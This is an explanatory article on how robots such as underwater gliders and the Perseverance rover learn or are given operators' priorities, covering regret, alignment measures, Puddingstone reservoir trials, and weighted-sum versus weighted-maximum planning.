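A poor route can come from an error in the weights, the risk map, the current forecast or the search, and these errors can look much the same to the operator. The robot may therefore plan a poor route even when it has learned the right priorities.

Suppose the operator's true α is 100. If the robot has learned 10, it aims for the original waypoint in the table, which costs 2.50 under the operator's α. The middle target would have cost 1.16, so the regret is 1.34. Now suppose the robot has correctly learned 100, but the shipping lane has moved since 2010 and the middle target's true expected risk is 3%. The robot still aims for the middle target, at a true cost of 3.80. The original waypoint would have cost 2.50, so the regret is 1.30.

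The two losses are almost equal, but only the first calls for a different α. In the second case, an operator who sees that the glider came too close to ships may raise α to 1000. The robot then picks the target 3 km away, at a true cost of 3.05, which is better than before but still worse than the original waypoint. On every other map, the robot will also deviate up to 10 km to avoid one percentage point of risk. A coactive learning program could make the same mistake, because it computes the features of a correction from the faulty map.

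A wrong current forecast changes the probabilities of the surfacing points, which can make a target look safe even if the map places every ship correctly. The search can also fail because the planner chooses each waypoint before considering the next. It may pick the best-scoring surfacing point for the first dive even though the second dive then has to start against a strong current. Changing α cannot reliably correct this.

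Engineers can tell these errors apart by changing one input at a time. They can replan with the operator's own value of α, with the currents the glider actually met, or with a slower, more thorough search, and see which change removes the problem. Simulations make this easy because the true values are known. At sea, engineers can tell little from a glider's collision-free return about whether the risk was 0.4% or 3%.

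### What the operator still decides

The operator supplies the waypoints, the planner refines them, and the operator chooses the final path. Hollinger and Sukhatme have the planner produce routes for several values of α, so the operator can choose a bold route, a cautious one, or one in between. Somers and Hollinger start from a learned value, but the operator can change it if the route strays too far or not far enough.

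This part of the system is therefore supervised, but only before the dive. Somers and Hollinger also describe a robot that plans by itself from the learned weights, and in their lake trial the planner produced complete routes that way. In the glider system, learning mainly saves the operator from finding α by trial and error. A poor estimate does less harm there if the operator notices it.

Noticing may be hard, because an operator who doesn't know the risks can judge only whether the new route still visits the right places. Somers and Hollinger consider it an advantage that the operator can draw a route without this knowledge, but to judge the trade-off, the operator would also need to see the estimated risk of each route. Choosing among several routes would then be a comparison of the kind described in the previous section, and the robot could learn from it. Somers and Hollinger list a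 similar idea, storing the operator's routes to improve later plans, as future work.

### A rover whose priorities people write down

Operators can also write down a robot's priorities instead of having it learn them, as the team for NASA's Perseverance Mars rover does. Like an AUV, the rover has limited contact with its operators, and its instructions must last for one or more Martian days, called sols. Since 5 October 2023, a program called the On-Board Planner has used the team's priorities to schedule the rover's activities.

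Before that, the rover started each activity at a fixed time. To be safe, the team assumed each activity would take a long time. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the older Curiosity rover in which activities finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next start time.

The new planner considers activities in order of priority, without using weights or calculating utility. For each activity, it looks for a time that satisfies the team's constraints, then checks whether the rover can warm up the necessary parts and has enough energy. If so, it schedules the activity and does not move or remove it while building the rest of the schedule.

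A strict order like this can produce a different plan from a weighted sum. Suppose the battery can supply 10 units of energy. The first activity needs 8 units and is worth 5 points to the scientists, and two others need 5 units each and are worth 4 points each. The rover's method schedules the first activity, for 5 points, and has too little energy left for either of the others. A planner that maximized utility would skip the first activity and do the other two, for 8 points. A strict order cannot represent the fact that two lesser activities together are worth more than the most important one.

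Even the order of activities is hard to choose, because nobody knows how long each will take or which ones will fail. Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) used a program that simulated many days and adjusted the priorities based on the results, which worked better than fixed priorities. An activity might then move up the list because it is hard to fit in, even if it is no more important than the others. The rover's priorities are partly settings for the search, so they do not directly describe what the scientists value.

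*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the team gave the planner more freedom in stages. In its first test on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities. When regular use began, it could start activities early or late and let them take more or less time, but had to keep them in order. Later, it could also reorder them, lengthen drives and add activities that the team had marked as optional.

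| People on Earth decide | The rover may decide |
|---|---|
| What each activity consists of | When it starts, within the permitted times |
| Which activities must follow others | The order of the rest |
| Which activities are optional | Whether there is time and energy for them |
| The latest time for driving and the lowest battery charge | How long to drive within those limits |

The rover revises its schedule about 16 times a sol, according to Chien's later talk *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026). It does so when it wakes up, when an activity fails or ends early or late, and at regular intervals.

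Some of the planner's features remain switched off. One would have let the rover choose between versions of an activity that use fewer or more resources, and another would have let scientists state a preferred time. These features come closest to a real trade-off. Waldram explains that the benefit of such features did not justify the effort of testing them and preparing the team to use them.

The planner has nevertheless made the rover more productive. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain of more than 10% in science productivity. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives an informal count covering more than 300 sols, in which the rover completed 96% of its optional activities. These added about 7.7% to the activities the team had requested outright. The high success rate also suggests that the forecasts on Earth are still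 too cautious, since the team could have requested most of these activities in the first place.

Neither figure measures whether the rover follows the scientists' priorities more closely. The gain comes mainly from better information, because the rover plans with its actual temperature, battery charge and progress, while the team on Earth has to guess them a day or more ahead. In the terms used for the glider, the On-Board Planner corrects forecast errors and does not change the priorities. The glider planner can allow for such errors but not correct them, because it sets the whole route in advance.

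Changes in timing sometimes improved the observations as well. The rover once filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, which suited the observation better, and a scientist remarked that "'optional' is our friend". The better timing was probably luck, because the planner looks for a time when the activity fits and has no information about when dust devils are most likely.

By late January 2025, the team had filed 159 anomaly reports for the whole mission, 25 of them related to the new system. Six of those 25 involved activities that failed, and none forced the team to return to the old method. By September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, or about 1.7 sols per plan. People therefore review the rover's priorities every day or two, so a mistake in them doesn't last long.

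This supervision takes a lot of work. More than 150 people took part in the training for the new system, and preparing a plan takes an average of 6.5 hours. A scientist with one AUV on a small boat has neither the staff nor the time, which is a practical reason to learn weights that can be reused across many missions. The rover's approach suits cases where people can list the activities they want and say when each is allowed. It is less suited to a survey in which the operator must accept a little more risk for a little more data with every metre of the route.

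### Letting a language model choose the waypoints

People usually choose the waypoints for a Mars rover's drive, and the rover finds its own way between them. Perseverance has covered more than 90% of its total distance this way (JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*, 2026). In December 2025, a language model chose the waypoints instead for two drives, one of 210 metres and one of 246 metres (JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

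The model, one of Anthropic's Claude models, identified hazards such as sand ripples and produced a continuous path with waypoints. According to Research & Development World, engineers then ran the commands through a detailed simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. They also made a few minor changes after looking at pictures taken from the ground. For example, they refined the route through one narrow corridor where these pictures showed the ripples more clearly. The engineers estimate that the method could halve route-planning time.

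That correction concerned the terrain, not anyone's priorities. The two drives show that a language model can propose a route that experts will accept with little editing and a rover can drive, but not whether the model would weigh a risky slope against a better rock as the scientists would. An underwater team could likewise use a language model to draft waypoints for a glider planner to refine. The planner would still need a value for α, and someone would have to check the draft before the dive.

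## Does the robot then plan as the person would?

Learned weights are useful only if they lead to plans the operator wants. Somers and Hollinger tested whether they do in an inlet of Puddingstone Reservoir in San Dimas, California. They used an EcoMapper, a propeller-driven AUV that can travel at 2 metres per second for up to ten hours and measures water temperature, depth and conductivity. The AUV stayed on the surface because of the inlet's depth and to keep the experiment simple.

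The two features were the water depth and the temperature along the route, which stood in for information and risk. Each mission followed the same steps:

1. A person corrected routes proposed by the robot, and the program learned weights for depth and temperature.
2. The AUV swept the inlet in closely spaced parallel lines, called a lawnmower pattern, to map both features.
3. The planner used the learned weights to choose a route on these maps, and the person planned a route with the same goal.
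4. The AUV drove both routes, and the researchers divided the depth summed along each one by the temperature summed along it.

In the earlier simulations, the person saw one map that already combined risk and information. Here the person saw separate maps of depth and temperature and had to weigh risk against information unaided. The program was also trained before the inlet survey, apparently on simulated maps, so the weights had to work in a place it had not seen.

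The first mission was to find deep, cold water. The second was to stay close to a depth of 6 metres and a temperature of 27 °C, with depth mattering more. The third was to follow the 6-metre depth contour and ignore everything else.

| Mission | Ratio of learned weights | Robot's route | Person's route | Gap between routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, cold water | 2.47 | 2.48 | 2.45 | 1% |
| 6 m and 27 °C | 2.56 | 1.564 | 1.495 | 5% |
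| 6 m contour | 9.81 | 1.078 | 1.205 | 11% |

For comparison, the AUV also drove a looser lawnmower pattern, which ecologists often use because it is easy to set up. The ratio for this pattern was 1.157.

### What the ratios can show

The robot's routes agree fairly well with the person's in all three missions, but they reproduce the learned ratio only in the first. The ratio in the robot's route was 61% of the learned one in the second mission and 11% in the third. Somers and Hollinger nevertheless conclude that the ratios match closely and that the robot follows the person's preferences.

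Somers and Hollinger explain that deep water in the lake tends to be cold, so some ratios could not be achieved. Even with a perfect planner, a ratio of weights also need not equal a ratio of features, for a geometric reason explained in the next section. Comparing the robot with the person is therefore more useful.

Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because the units are unclear. A depth of 6 metres divided by 27 °C is about 0.22, far below any ratio in the table. At 27 °C, a ratio of 2.48 would require an average depth of 67 metres. The researchers must have scaled the features, but they don't explain how. In the last two missions, the features probably measured closeness to a target, since the third set of weights was 19.34 for sampling a depth of 6 metres and 1.97 for sampling a temperature of 27.7 °C. If so, the ratios for different missions don't measure the same thing.

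The signs are also inconsistent. For the first mission, Somers and Hollinger's conference paper gives the learned ratio as −2.47, the robot's as −2.48 and the person's as +2.45. Their later journal paper makes all three positive. A negative learned ratio makes sense for someone who wants more depth and less temperature, because the two weights have opposite signs. But routes with ratios of −2.48 and +2.45 would be very different, so the mismatch is more likely a misprint, though readers can't check this without the feature totals.

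The lawnmower route raises a more serious problem. Its ratio is 53% below the person's in the first mission and 23% below in the second, but only 4% below in the third. If the features were the same, a routine sweep came closer to the person's ratio than the robot's plan did, so the ratio cannot distinguish a learned plan from a sweep. If the features were different, the third mission has no baseline. The conference paper calls the lawnmower ratio "significantly different" from the one the person wanted but gives no measured ratios for the third mission, while the journal paper adds those ratios and omits the remark.

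The robot probably succeeded in the third mission, because its plotted route closely follows the 6-metre contour. The average difference from 6 metres along each route would have shown this better. A ratio also doesn't measure how much the robot collects, since a route twice as long through the same water has the same ratio. *Enabling human-robot cooperation in scientific exploration of bandwidth-limited environments* uses a more informative score, the number of scientifically relevant observations, when it compares learned routes with lawnmower routes.

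The trial was also very small. The robot and the person each planned each mission only once, so there is no way to tell whether a gap of 11% is large or within the normal variation of one person's plans. The preferences were the researchers' own, and Somers and Hollinger call for tests with a range of experts.

Eight years later, *User-Friendly Robot Planners for Scientific Data Collection* (Rankin, 2023) still listed defining trade-offs as a key gap between research and practice. Rankin worked in the same laboratory and was recruiting scientists for a new study. An earlier study there had 50 participants, but most were roboticists, and it tested explanations of a robot's decisions rather than learned weights.

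### Three measures of success

Researchers can compare the robot's learned weights or its path with the operator's, or measure how much utility the operator loses by following the robot's plan. The Puddingstone trial compared paths by their ratios, and the off-road studies compared them by distance.

| Measure | What researchers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | The operator's true weights | Ignores how the weights affect the plan |
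| Similar paths | A path planned by the operator | Treats the operator's mistakes as correct |
| Low regret | The operator's true weights | Can change from one place to another |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examined the first and last of these. A common measure of similar weights is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights w′ and the true weights w\*:

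alignment = (w′ · w\*) / (‖w′‖ × ‖w\*‖)

Alignment equals 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, whatever their overall size. Unlike the distance that Somers and Hollinger measured in their simulations, it is therefore unaffected by harmless differences in scale. But it doesn't show how much an error in the proportions will affect the robot's plans.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate this with a vehicle that follows Dubins paths, which are made of straight lines and arcs. The planner chooses how tight the turns are. The user wants a short, smooth path with little jerk (sudden change in acceleration), and gives length and smoothness a weight of 0.5 each. Two estimates of these weights are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

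| Estimated weights | Alignment | Regret, first destination | Regret, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B: (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Estimates A and B have the same alignment, but on the way to the first destination, the cost to the user of B's path is more than six times that of A's. For the second destination, B leads to the user's best path and A doesn't. A researcher who tested only the first destination would choose A, which is the wrong estimate for the second.

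This happens because a plan often stays the same over a range of weights, as the glider's did, and then changes suddenly. A robot may keep passing an obstacle on the left as the weight on path length grows, then switch to the right at some value. An error in the weights may therefore leave the plan unchanged, or it may put the robot on the wrong side of the obstacle.

### How bad the measures can be

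Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved two worst-case results. Even if the learned weights are almost perfectly aligned with the true ones, there is no limit to how much utility the user can lose. And even if a robot using the learned weights earns almost all the possible reward on a training map, there are other maps where it earns almost none.

The harbour example can illustrate the first result. Suppose the true weights for risk and information are (−10, 30) and the robot has learned (−11, 30), which gives an alignment above 0.999. One path has 4 more units of risk and 1.4 more units of information than another. The operator would gain −40 + 42 = 2 if the robot took the first path, but the robot calculates −44 + 42 = −2 and rejects it. If both differences were 100 times as large, the robot would make the same choice and the operator would lose 200.

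The loss grows without limit only because the features do. If the planner finds the best path under the learned weights, that path scores at least as well under them as the operator's best path does. It follows that

regret ≤ ‖w\* − w′‖ × ‖φ(best path) − φ(robot's path)‖

In the example, the weights differ by 1 and the features by about 4.2, so the regret of 2 is within the limit. In a real survey, the battery and the size of the area restrict how much risk or information a path can have. Weights that are nearly right on the same scale therefore give some protection, though perhaps not enough to be useful.

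Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested more ordinary cases by simulating three planning problems: a vehicle on Dubins paths near people, a car in traffic, and a robot arm serving drinks. They drew 100 random lists of weights, took some of them as the users' true weights, and treated every list as a possible estimate. They repeated this 40 times, giving 1,000 combinations of user and scene. The table shows average correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

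| Problem | Features | Alignment and reward | Training reward and test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle near people | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Car in traffic | 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Arm serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Alignment predicted reward poorly in all three problems, and the results varied widely between users and scenes. For the vehicle, the correlation between alignment and reward ranged from −0.3 to 0.96. In some scenes almost any weights worked well, while in others weights with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the normalized reward.

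Reward in training was a better guide, at least for the arm. In the car problem, the average rank correlation was 0.76, so estimates that did better in training usually did better in testing, though the relationship was not linear. Wilde, Kulić and Smith had found a much stronger link in the same driving simulation. The newer study used random estimates instead of learned ones, which may explain part of the difference. Learned estimates are usually closer to the true weights, so the newer averages may not apply to them.

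Regret is still the best of the three measures because it shows what the operator loses. But low regret in one harbour may only mean that the harbour was easy, so researchers should measure regret at several new sites. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also suggest choosing test scenes in which the learned weights are likely to fail.

With a real operator, however, researchers don't know the true weights, so they can't calculate the regret. They can instead hold back some of the operator's choices and check how well the learned weights predict them. The result depends on which choices they hold back, since any reasonable weights would predict that an operator prefers a safe, informative path to a dangerous, useless one.

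### When the person plans badly

Comparing the robot's path with the person's assumes that the person planned well. Somers and Hollinger want the robot to mimic the person and also to improve on the person's planning, but any improvement makes the paths less alike. If the operator accidentally plans a path through the edge of a ferry lane, a robot with the right priorities should stay out of the lane.

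To plan as the person would, the robot has to separate the person's mistakes from their preferences. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) estimates a person's skill and preferences together. It defines skill as how well a person's actions serve their own goals. An expert nearly always takes one of the best actions, while a novice often takes poor ones.

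The program starts with a list of possible operators, each with a set of weights and a level of skill. After each demonstration, it updates how probable each one is, as in the earlier harbour example. A detour into the ferry lane could come from a skilled operator who doesn't mind ferries or a clumsy one who does. If the same operator makes many inconsistent detours, the second explanation becomes more likely.

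In simulations, artificial users steered a robot through areas with preferred roads, slow zones and places to avoid. The program could usually identify a user's skill as high, medium or low after about five demonstrations, and it estimated users' preferences well after about 15. When it assumed the wrong skill level, regret was about 100 times as high.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers deliberately chose a wrong skill level, while the joint method had the correct answer on its list. When the correct answer was missing from the list, regret was about six times as high. A slower method that searched the whole range of weights and skill levels reduced regret in those cases by a factor of about 2.5.

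Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also used data from six people who had drawn roads and restricted areas on a warehouse floor plan and then steered a simulated robot through it by remote control. The program estimated that three of them were fairly skilled and three were not. One of the less skilled people took 176 steps, changed direction 39 times and broke the road rules 40 times. A route planned with the preferences inferred for this person took 110 steps, changed direction 3 times and broke no road rules.

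This looks like a clear improvement, but another case is less convincing. A person in the more skilled group drew preferred roads as part of the robot's instructions, then used them for 86 of 148 steps while driving. The program calculated that the roads didn't matter to this person, and the new route never used them. The person may have stopped caring about the roads while driving, or the program may have got this person's priorities wrong because it had only one demonstration. The researchers had no record of the true preferences to check against, and they don't report asking anyone which route was better.

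The method can also mistake a missing feature for a lack of skill. For example, an operator who steers around the unmapped fishing nets may look clumsy. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on its features fully capturing the person's preferences.

### Whether people want to be imitated

Even a skilled person may want the robot to behave differently from how they would. Basu writes in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* that autonomous cars have traditionally learned from expert drivers, on the assumption that the demonstrations show ideal driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people want a car that drives as they do.

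Fifteen students drove a simulated car through 14 traffic situations, such as merging and turning at junctions. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations, driven in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. They didn't know that one of the styles was theirs.

People in a pilot study had recognized their own driving from quirks such as jerky steering. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the steering and brakes, smoothed the recorded paths, and changed the scenery and the order of the situations. They kept the traffic and the distances between cars, which the students were supposed to judge.

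On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one situation. The preference for a more defensive style was significant in only two of the four tests, and in one of the others the students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own.

The students were also poor at recognizing their own style. Depending on the situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their real style.

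The study was small, the simulator didn't move, and the students could only choose among four styles. It shows that a person's own driving can be a poor guide to what that person wants, but it doesn't show which style would have been ideal.

The gap may be smaller for an AUV operator, who isn't a passenger and plans the route on a map either way. However, the trouble people had recognizing their own style could affect any operator. A scientist who looks at the robot's route and says "That's how I would have done it" may only mean that the route looks good.

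Basu and colleagues conclude that cars need other guidance besides demonstrations. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combined demonstrations with comparisons between paths. Users rated the resulting robot as better at learning the behaviour they wanted than one trained by a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Such ratings are more useful than measuring how closely the robot copied the users.

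### A blind choice at a new site

A better version of the Puddingstone trial would let operators choose between their own plan and the robot's without knowing which was which. The operators should be scientists who didn't build the system. Each would first teach the robot on a few maps, then receive a map of a new site and plan a route there by hand. The robot would plan a route for the same site under the same length limit.

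A few weeks later, the operator would see both routes and pick one for the mission. The researchers would have to disguise the routes, as Basu and colleagues did, because a person may place ten neat waypoints where a planner places sixty. They could redraw both routes with the same waypoint spacing and smooth out small kinks, as long as this didn't noticeably change the risk or the information.

If operators chose the robot's route over their own about half the time, they would be judging its plans about as good as theirs. If they chose it more often, the robot would have improved on their planning but would fail a test of similarity.

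This result alone wouldn't show that the learned weights were responsible, because a good planner might produce attractive routes with almost any weights. So the operator should also compare the robot's route with a lawnmower route and with one planned using another operator's weights. If operators liked the route with someone else's weights just as much, learning their individual priorities would have added nothing at that site.

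The test would need far more than three missions. If operators chose the robot's route in 10 of 20 independent comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 50 of 100, the range would narrow to 40% to 60%. Most of these comparisons could use existing maps, without a vehicle.

Operators can also choose badly, so they should have the same risk and information maps as the planner. They should also answer some of the questions twice, so researchers can see how consistent their answers are. For a few sites, the AUV could drive both routes, and the operator could choose between the two sets of data without knowing which route produced which. This would test the plan by the data the scientist receives, but it would take two dives instead of one.

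## When no path offers the desired trade-off

For the mission along the 6-metre contour, the robot in the lake trial learned a ratio of weights of 9.81, but the ratio of feature values measured along its route was 1.078. The correlation between depth and temperature in the lake explains only part of this gap, because the two ratios measure different things and would usually differ even if depth and temperature were unrelated.

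### A rate of exchange

The ratio between two weights is a rate of exchange. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. If one unit of depth is worth ten units of coldness, the operator would give up to ten units of coldness for one more unit of depth. That doesn't mean the operator wants a path with ten times as much depth as coldness, just as someone who would swap ten kilograms of potatoes for one kilogram of coffee doesn't necessarily want ten times as much coffee as potatoes.

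A measured ratio also depends on where the scale starts, even though the starting point doesn't affect the plan. If an engineer adds 10 to every path's cold score, every utility rises by the same amount and the planner chooses the same path. But the ratio for a path with a depth score of 9 and a cold score of 7.5 falls from 1.2 to 0.51. Switching from Celsius to kelvin has a similar effect, reducing the ratio of 6 metres to 27 °C from 0.22 to 0.02.

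### Sliding a line across the achievable set

A graph can show which path a planner will choose. Each path is a point, with its depth score on the horizontal axis and its cold score on the vertical axis, and higher is better on both. The points make up the achievable set, all the combinations of feature values that some path in that place can deliver.

Let r be the depth weight divided by the cold weight. The planner then looks for the path with the highest value of

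U = r × depth score + cold score

Points with the same utility lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and r sets its steepness. In effect, the planner slides this line up and to the right, without turning it, and chooses the path at the last achievable point the line touches. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes weighted-sum planning in the same geometric way.

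Suppose a lake offers three paths.

| Path | Depth, cold | Depth ÷ cold | U at r = 0.1 | U at r = 0.3 | U at r = 2.56 | U at r = 9.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7.5 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 10.2 | **30.5** | **95.8** |
| B | 8, 8 | 1.0 | 8.8 | **10.4** | 28.5 | 86.5 |
| C | 6, 8.4 | 0.71 | **9.0** | 10.2 | 23.8 | 67.3 |

Path A has 1 more unit of depth than B and 0.5 fewer units of coldness, so it scores higher than B when r is above 0.5. B has 2 more units of depth than C and 0.4 fewer units of coldness, so it scores higher than C when r is above 0.2. The planner therefore chooses A when r is above 0.5, B when r is between 0.2 and 0.5, and C when r is below 0.2.

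The last two columns use the ratios that the robot learned for its second and third lake missions. Both ratios lead to path A, which has only 1.2 times as much depth as coldness. No weights can produce a higher ratio here because no path has one.

The operator is better off without a path that matches the learned ratio. A path with a depth score of 9 and a ratio of 9.81 would have a cold score of 0.92. It would be as deep as A but much warmer, so anyone who wants both depth and coldness would prefer A.

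The two ratios agree for every r only if the outer edge of the achievable set is a quarter circle centred on zero. The line then touches the edge where the depth score is r times the cold score. We have no reason to expect a lake to produce that shape, so the close match in the first lake mission (2.47 learned, 2.48 measured) is weak evidence that the robot had the right weights.

People can also misjudge the rate of exchange. Parnell and Trainor (2009) point out that a feature's weight depends on both its importance and how much it varies, and that many analysts consider only importance. Across these three paths, depth varies by 3 units and coldness by only 0.9. An operator who cares equally about going from worst to best on each has r = 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.3 and should get path B. But if the operator says only that depth and coldness matter equally, an engineer may enter equal weights, and the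 robot will take path A.

### How correlation narrows the choice

In the example, the deepest path is also fairly cold, as expected in a lake where deep water warms slowly. The scores of all possible paths then form a narrow band from shallow and warm to deep and cold. An operator who wants depth and coldness needs only the deep, cold end of the band, where the few competing paths are similar.

If the cold and depth scores were perfectly correlated and equal for every path, a path scoring (x, x) would have a utility of (r + 1)x. The path with the largest x would win for every positive r, and its ratio would always be 1.

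If depth and temperature were unrelated, the best paths might instead score (9, 3), (7, 7) and (3, 9). Their ratios range from 3 to 0.33, much wider than in the first lake. The planner would choose the first path when r is above 2 and the last when r is below 0.5. But it would still choose the first path for learned ratios of both 2.56 and 9.81, and the measured ratio would be 3 in either case. Correlation narrows the range of ratios the robot can achieve, but removing it doesn't make the robot reproduce the learned ratio.

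Somers and Hollinger mention another effect of correlation. If an operator cares a lot about depth and only a little about coldness, the planned path will probably look as if both mattered equally, so an observer who sees only the path could easily misread the operator's priorities.

Correlation helps this operator because the two desirable things come together, but in a harbour, information may come with risk. Suppose risk rises by 2 units for each unit of information, so that a path with information x has risk 2x. With weights of (−10, 30) for risk and information, the utility is 10x, and the planner goes as far into the harbour as it can. With weights of (−30, 30), the utility is −30x, and it goes no further than it must. An operator who wants the robot to go halfway cannot get that plan from any weights, except by luck when all the paths tie.

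### Weights that lead to the same path

Many lists of weights make path A the best path. *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (Wilde, 2020) calls such a set of weights an equivalence region. Two lists of weights belong to the same region if their best paths have the same feature values. The lake example has three regions, with boundaries at r = 0.2 and r = 0.5.

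Wilde proves that these regions are convex, meaning that if two lists of weights lead to the same path, every weighted average of the two does too. For a path to be the best, it must score at least as well as every alternative. Each comparison sets a linear limit on the weights, like "r is at least 0.5", and the region contains all the weights that satisfy every limit.

Engineers can use this to check whether they have learned enough. If they know only that an operator's ratio lies between 2.56 and 9.81, they can plan with each of those two limits. Both give path A, so every value in between does too, and more questions would not improve the plan for this lake. With more than two features, they would have to check every corner of the range of possible weights. Wilde notes that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of answers, so this soon becomes impractical.

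The regions also simplify learning, because Wilde's program assigns one probability to each region rather than one to each of infinitely many weights. It updates these probabilities after each answer, much as in the earlier harbour example. If some weights in a region favour one path and some favour the other, the answer counts neither for nor against that region.

There can be as many regions as routes from start to goal, so listing them all is too slow on a large map, and the program works with a sample. The regions also change from place to place, so 2.56 and 9.81 would lead to different paths in a lake where the boundary between two regions is at 5.

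### A good path that no weights select

If we add a fourth path, E, with a depth score of 7 and a cold score of 8.1, no other path beats it on both scores. A and B are warmer, and C is shallower. Researchers call such a path Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves one feature without worsening another.

But no weighted sum selects E. It beats B only if r is below 0.1, and C only if r is above 0.3, so no value of r does both. On the graph, the straight line from B to C passes above E, reaching a cold score of 8.2 at a depth of 7. E therefore sits in a dent in the edge of the achievable set, so the planner's sliding line always touches B or C last. The same geometry kept the planner from choosing the path with risk 2 and information 1.4 for the operator with a risk ceiling.

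The standard reference for this limit is Das and Dennis (1997), *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. They describe the limit as already well known and argue geometrically that varying the weights reaches every part of the Pareto-optimal edge only if the edge has no dents.

If the operator's priorities are a weighted sum, the robot loses nothing by missing E, because B or C is always better. But a scientist may need a depth score of at least 7 for the samples to be useful, and want the coldest water among the paths that meet that requirement. E is the best path for that scientist. Alternating between B and C on different days would give a better average than E, but half the dives would be too shallow.

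It is hard to know how many operators are like this. In a study by Wilde, people set traffic rules for a robot and then chose between routes. For 4 of the 31 participants, no single list of weights could explain their answers across several tasks. Those four may have made mistakes or may not have been thinking in weighted sums.

### Planning by the largest shortfall

A different rule can select E. First find the best score that any path achieves on each feature, here 9 for depth and 8.4 for coldness. Then measure how far each path falls short of these scores, multiply each shortfall by a weight, and choose the path whose larger result is smallest:

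minimize max(w₁ × depth shortfall, w₂ × cold shortfall)

With weights of 1 for depth and 7 for coldness, the results are as follows.

| Path | Depth shortfall × 1 | Cold shortfall × 7 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| B | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| E | 2 | 2.1 | **2.1** |

If the depth weight stays at 1, the rule picks E for any cold weight between 5 and 10. It picks C above 10, B between about 1.1 and 5, and A below about 1.1. Each of the four paths now has weights that select it, because points with equal value form a right-angled corner, which can reach into a dent where a straight line cannot.

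The mathematics is well established, but the rule is uncommon in robot planning. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) argues for using it. The paper calls the rule the weighted maximum and adds a small multiple of the sum of all the costs to break ties. Without this addition, the rule could not distinguish E from a path with the same cold score and a depth of 6.95, because the larger result is 2.1 for both.

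They planned with 200 random lists of weights in each of four simulated problems and counted the clearly different paths that each rule found.

| Problem | Paths from weighted sum | Paths from weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Passing two obstacles | 9 | 17 |
| Car in traffic | 22 | 29 |
| Route network, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 |
| Route network, closest approach to obstacles | 6 | 10 |

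Dents are common near obstacles because a robot can pass on either side, and there may be no smooth series of paths from one side to the other. In a similar test with 2,000 random lists of weights, Kalavadia and colleagues found 15 Pareto-optimal paths with the weighted sum and 69 with the weighted maximum. Some of the extra paths went between obstacles, a compromise that the weighted sum never found.

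The weighted sum may do better in practice than these counts suggest. In a test with risk as a third feature, the weighted sum found 37 paths and the weighted maximum found 74. But the two sets covered nearly the same share of the range of trade-offs, scoring 0.77 and 0.79 on a measure of coverage, so many of the extra paths must have been close to ones the weighted sum had already found. Kalavadia and colleagues, who ran the test, also prove that the largest weighted cost of the path the weighted sum picks is at most n times the lowest possible with the same weights, where n is the number of features. In the lake example, with weights of 1 and 7, the weighted sum picks C, whose larger weighted cost is 3.0, while the lowest possible is 2.1.

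The weighted maximum is also much harder to compute on a map divided into discrete steps. Suppose two partial routes reach the same point with values of (2, 0) and (0, 1.5) on two objectives to be minimized. Under an equally weighted sum, the second route is better and stays better whatever comes next, so the planner can discard the first. The second also has the smaller maximum, 1.5 against 2. But if the rest of the trip adds (0, 2), the values become (2, 2) and (0, 3.5), and the first route now has the smaller maximum. The planner therefore has to keep every partial route that no other beats on every objective, and the number of these can grow exponentially.

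Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora kept the search manageable by limiting how many partial routes the planner could store for each point. On a network of 2,000 points, a limit of 50 routes per point gave almost perfect results in under three seconds. Using an estimate of the remaining distance to guide the search cut the time to under half a second.

Kalavadia and colleagues instead start with a rough path, cut out a stretch, and replan it using an ordinary weighted sum with different weights. They repeat this many times and keep the best result. This works because a path like E may lie in a dent when the planner considers the whole trip, even though a weighted sum can find each of its stretches.

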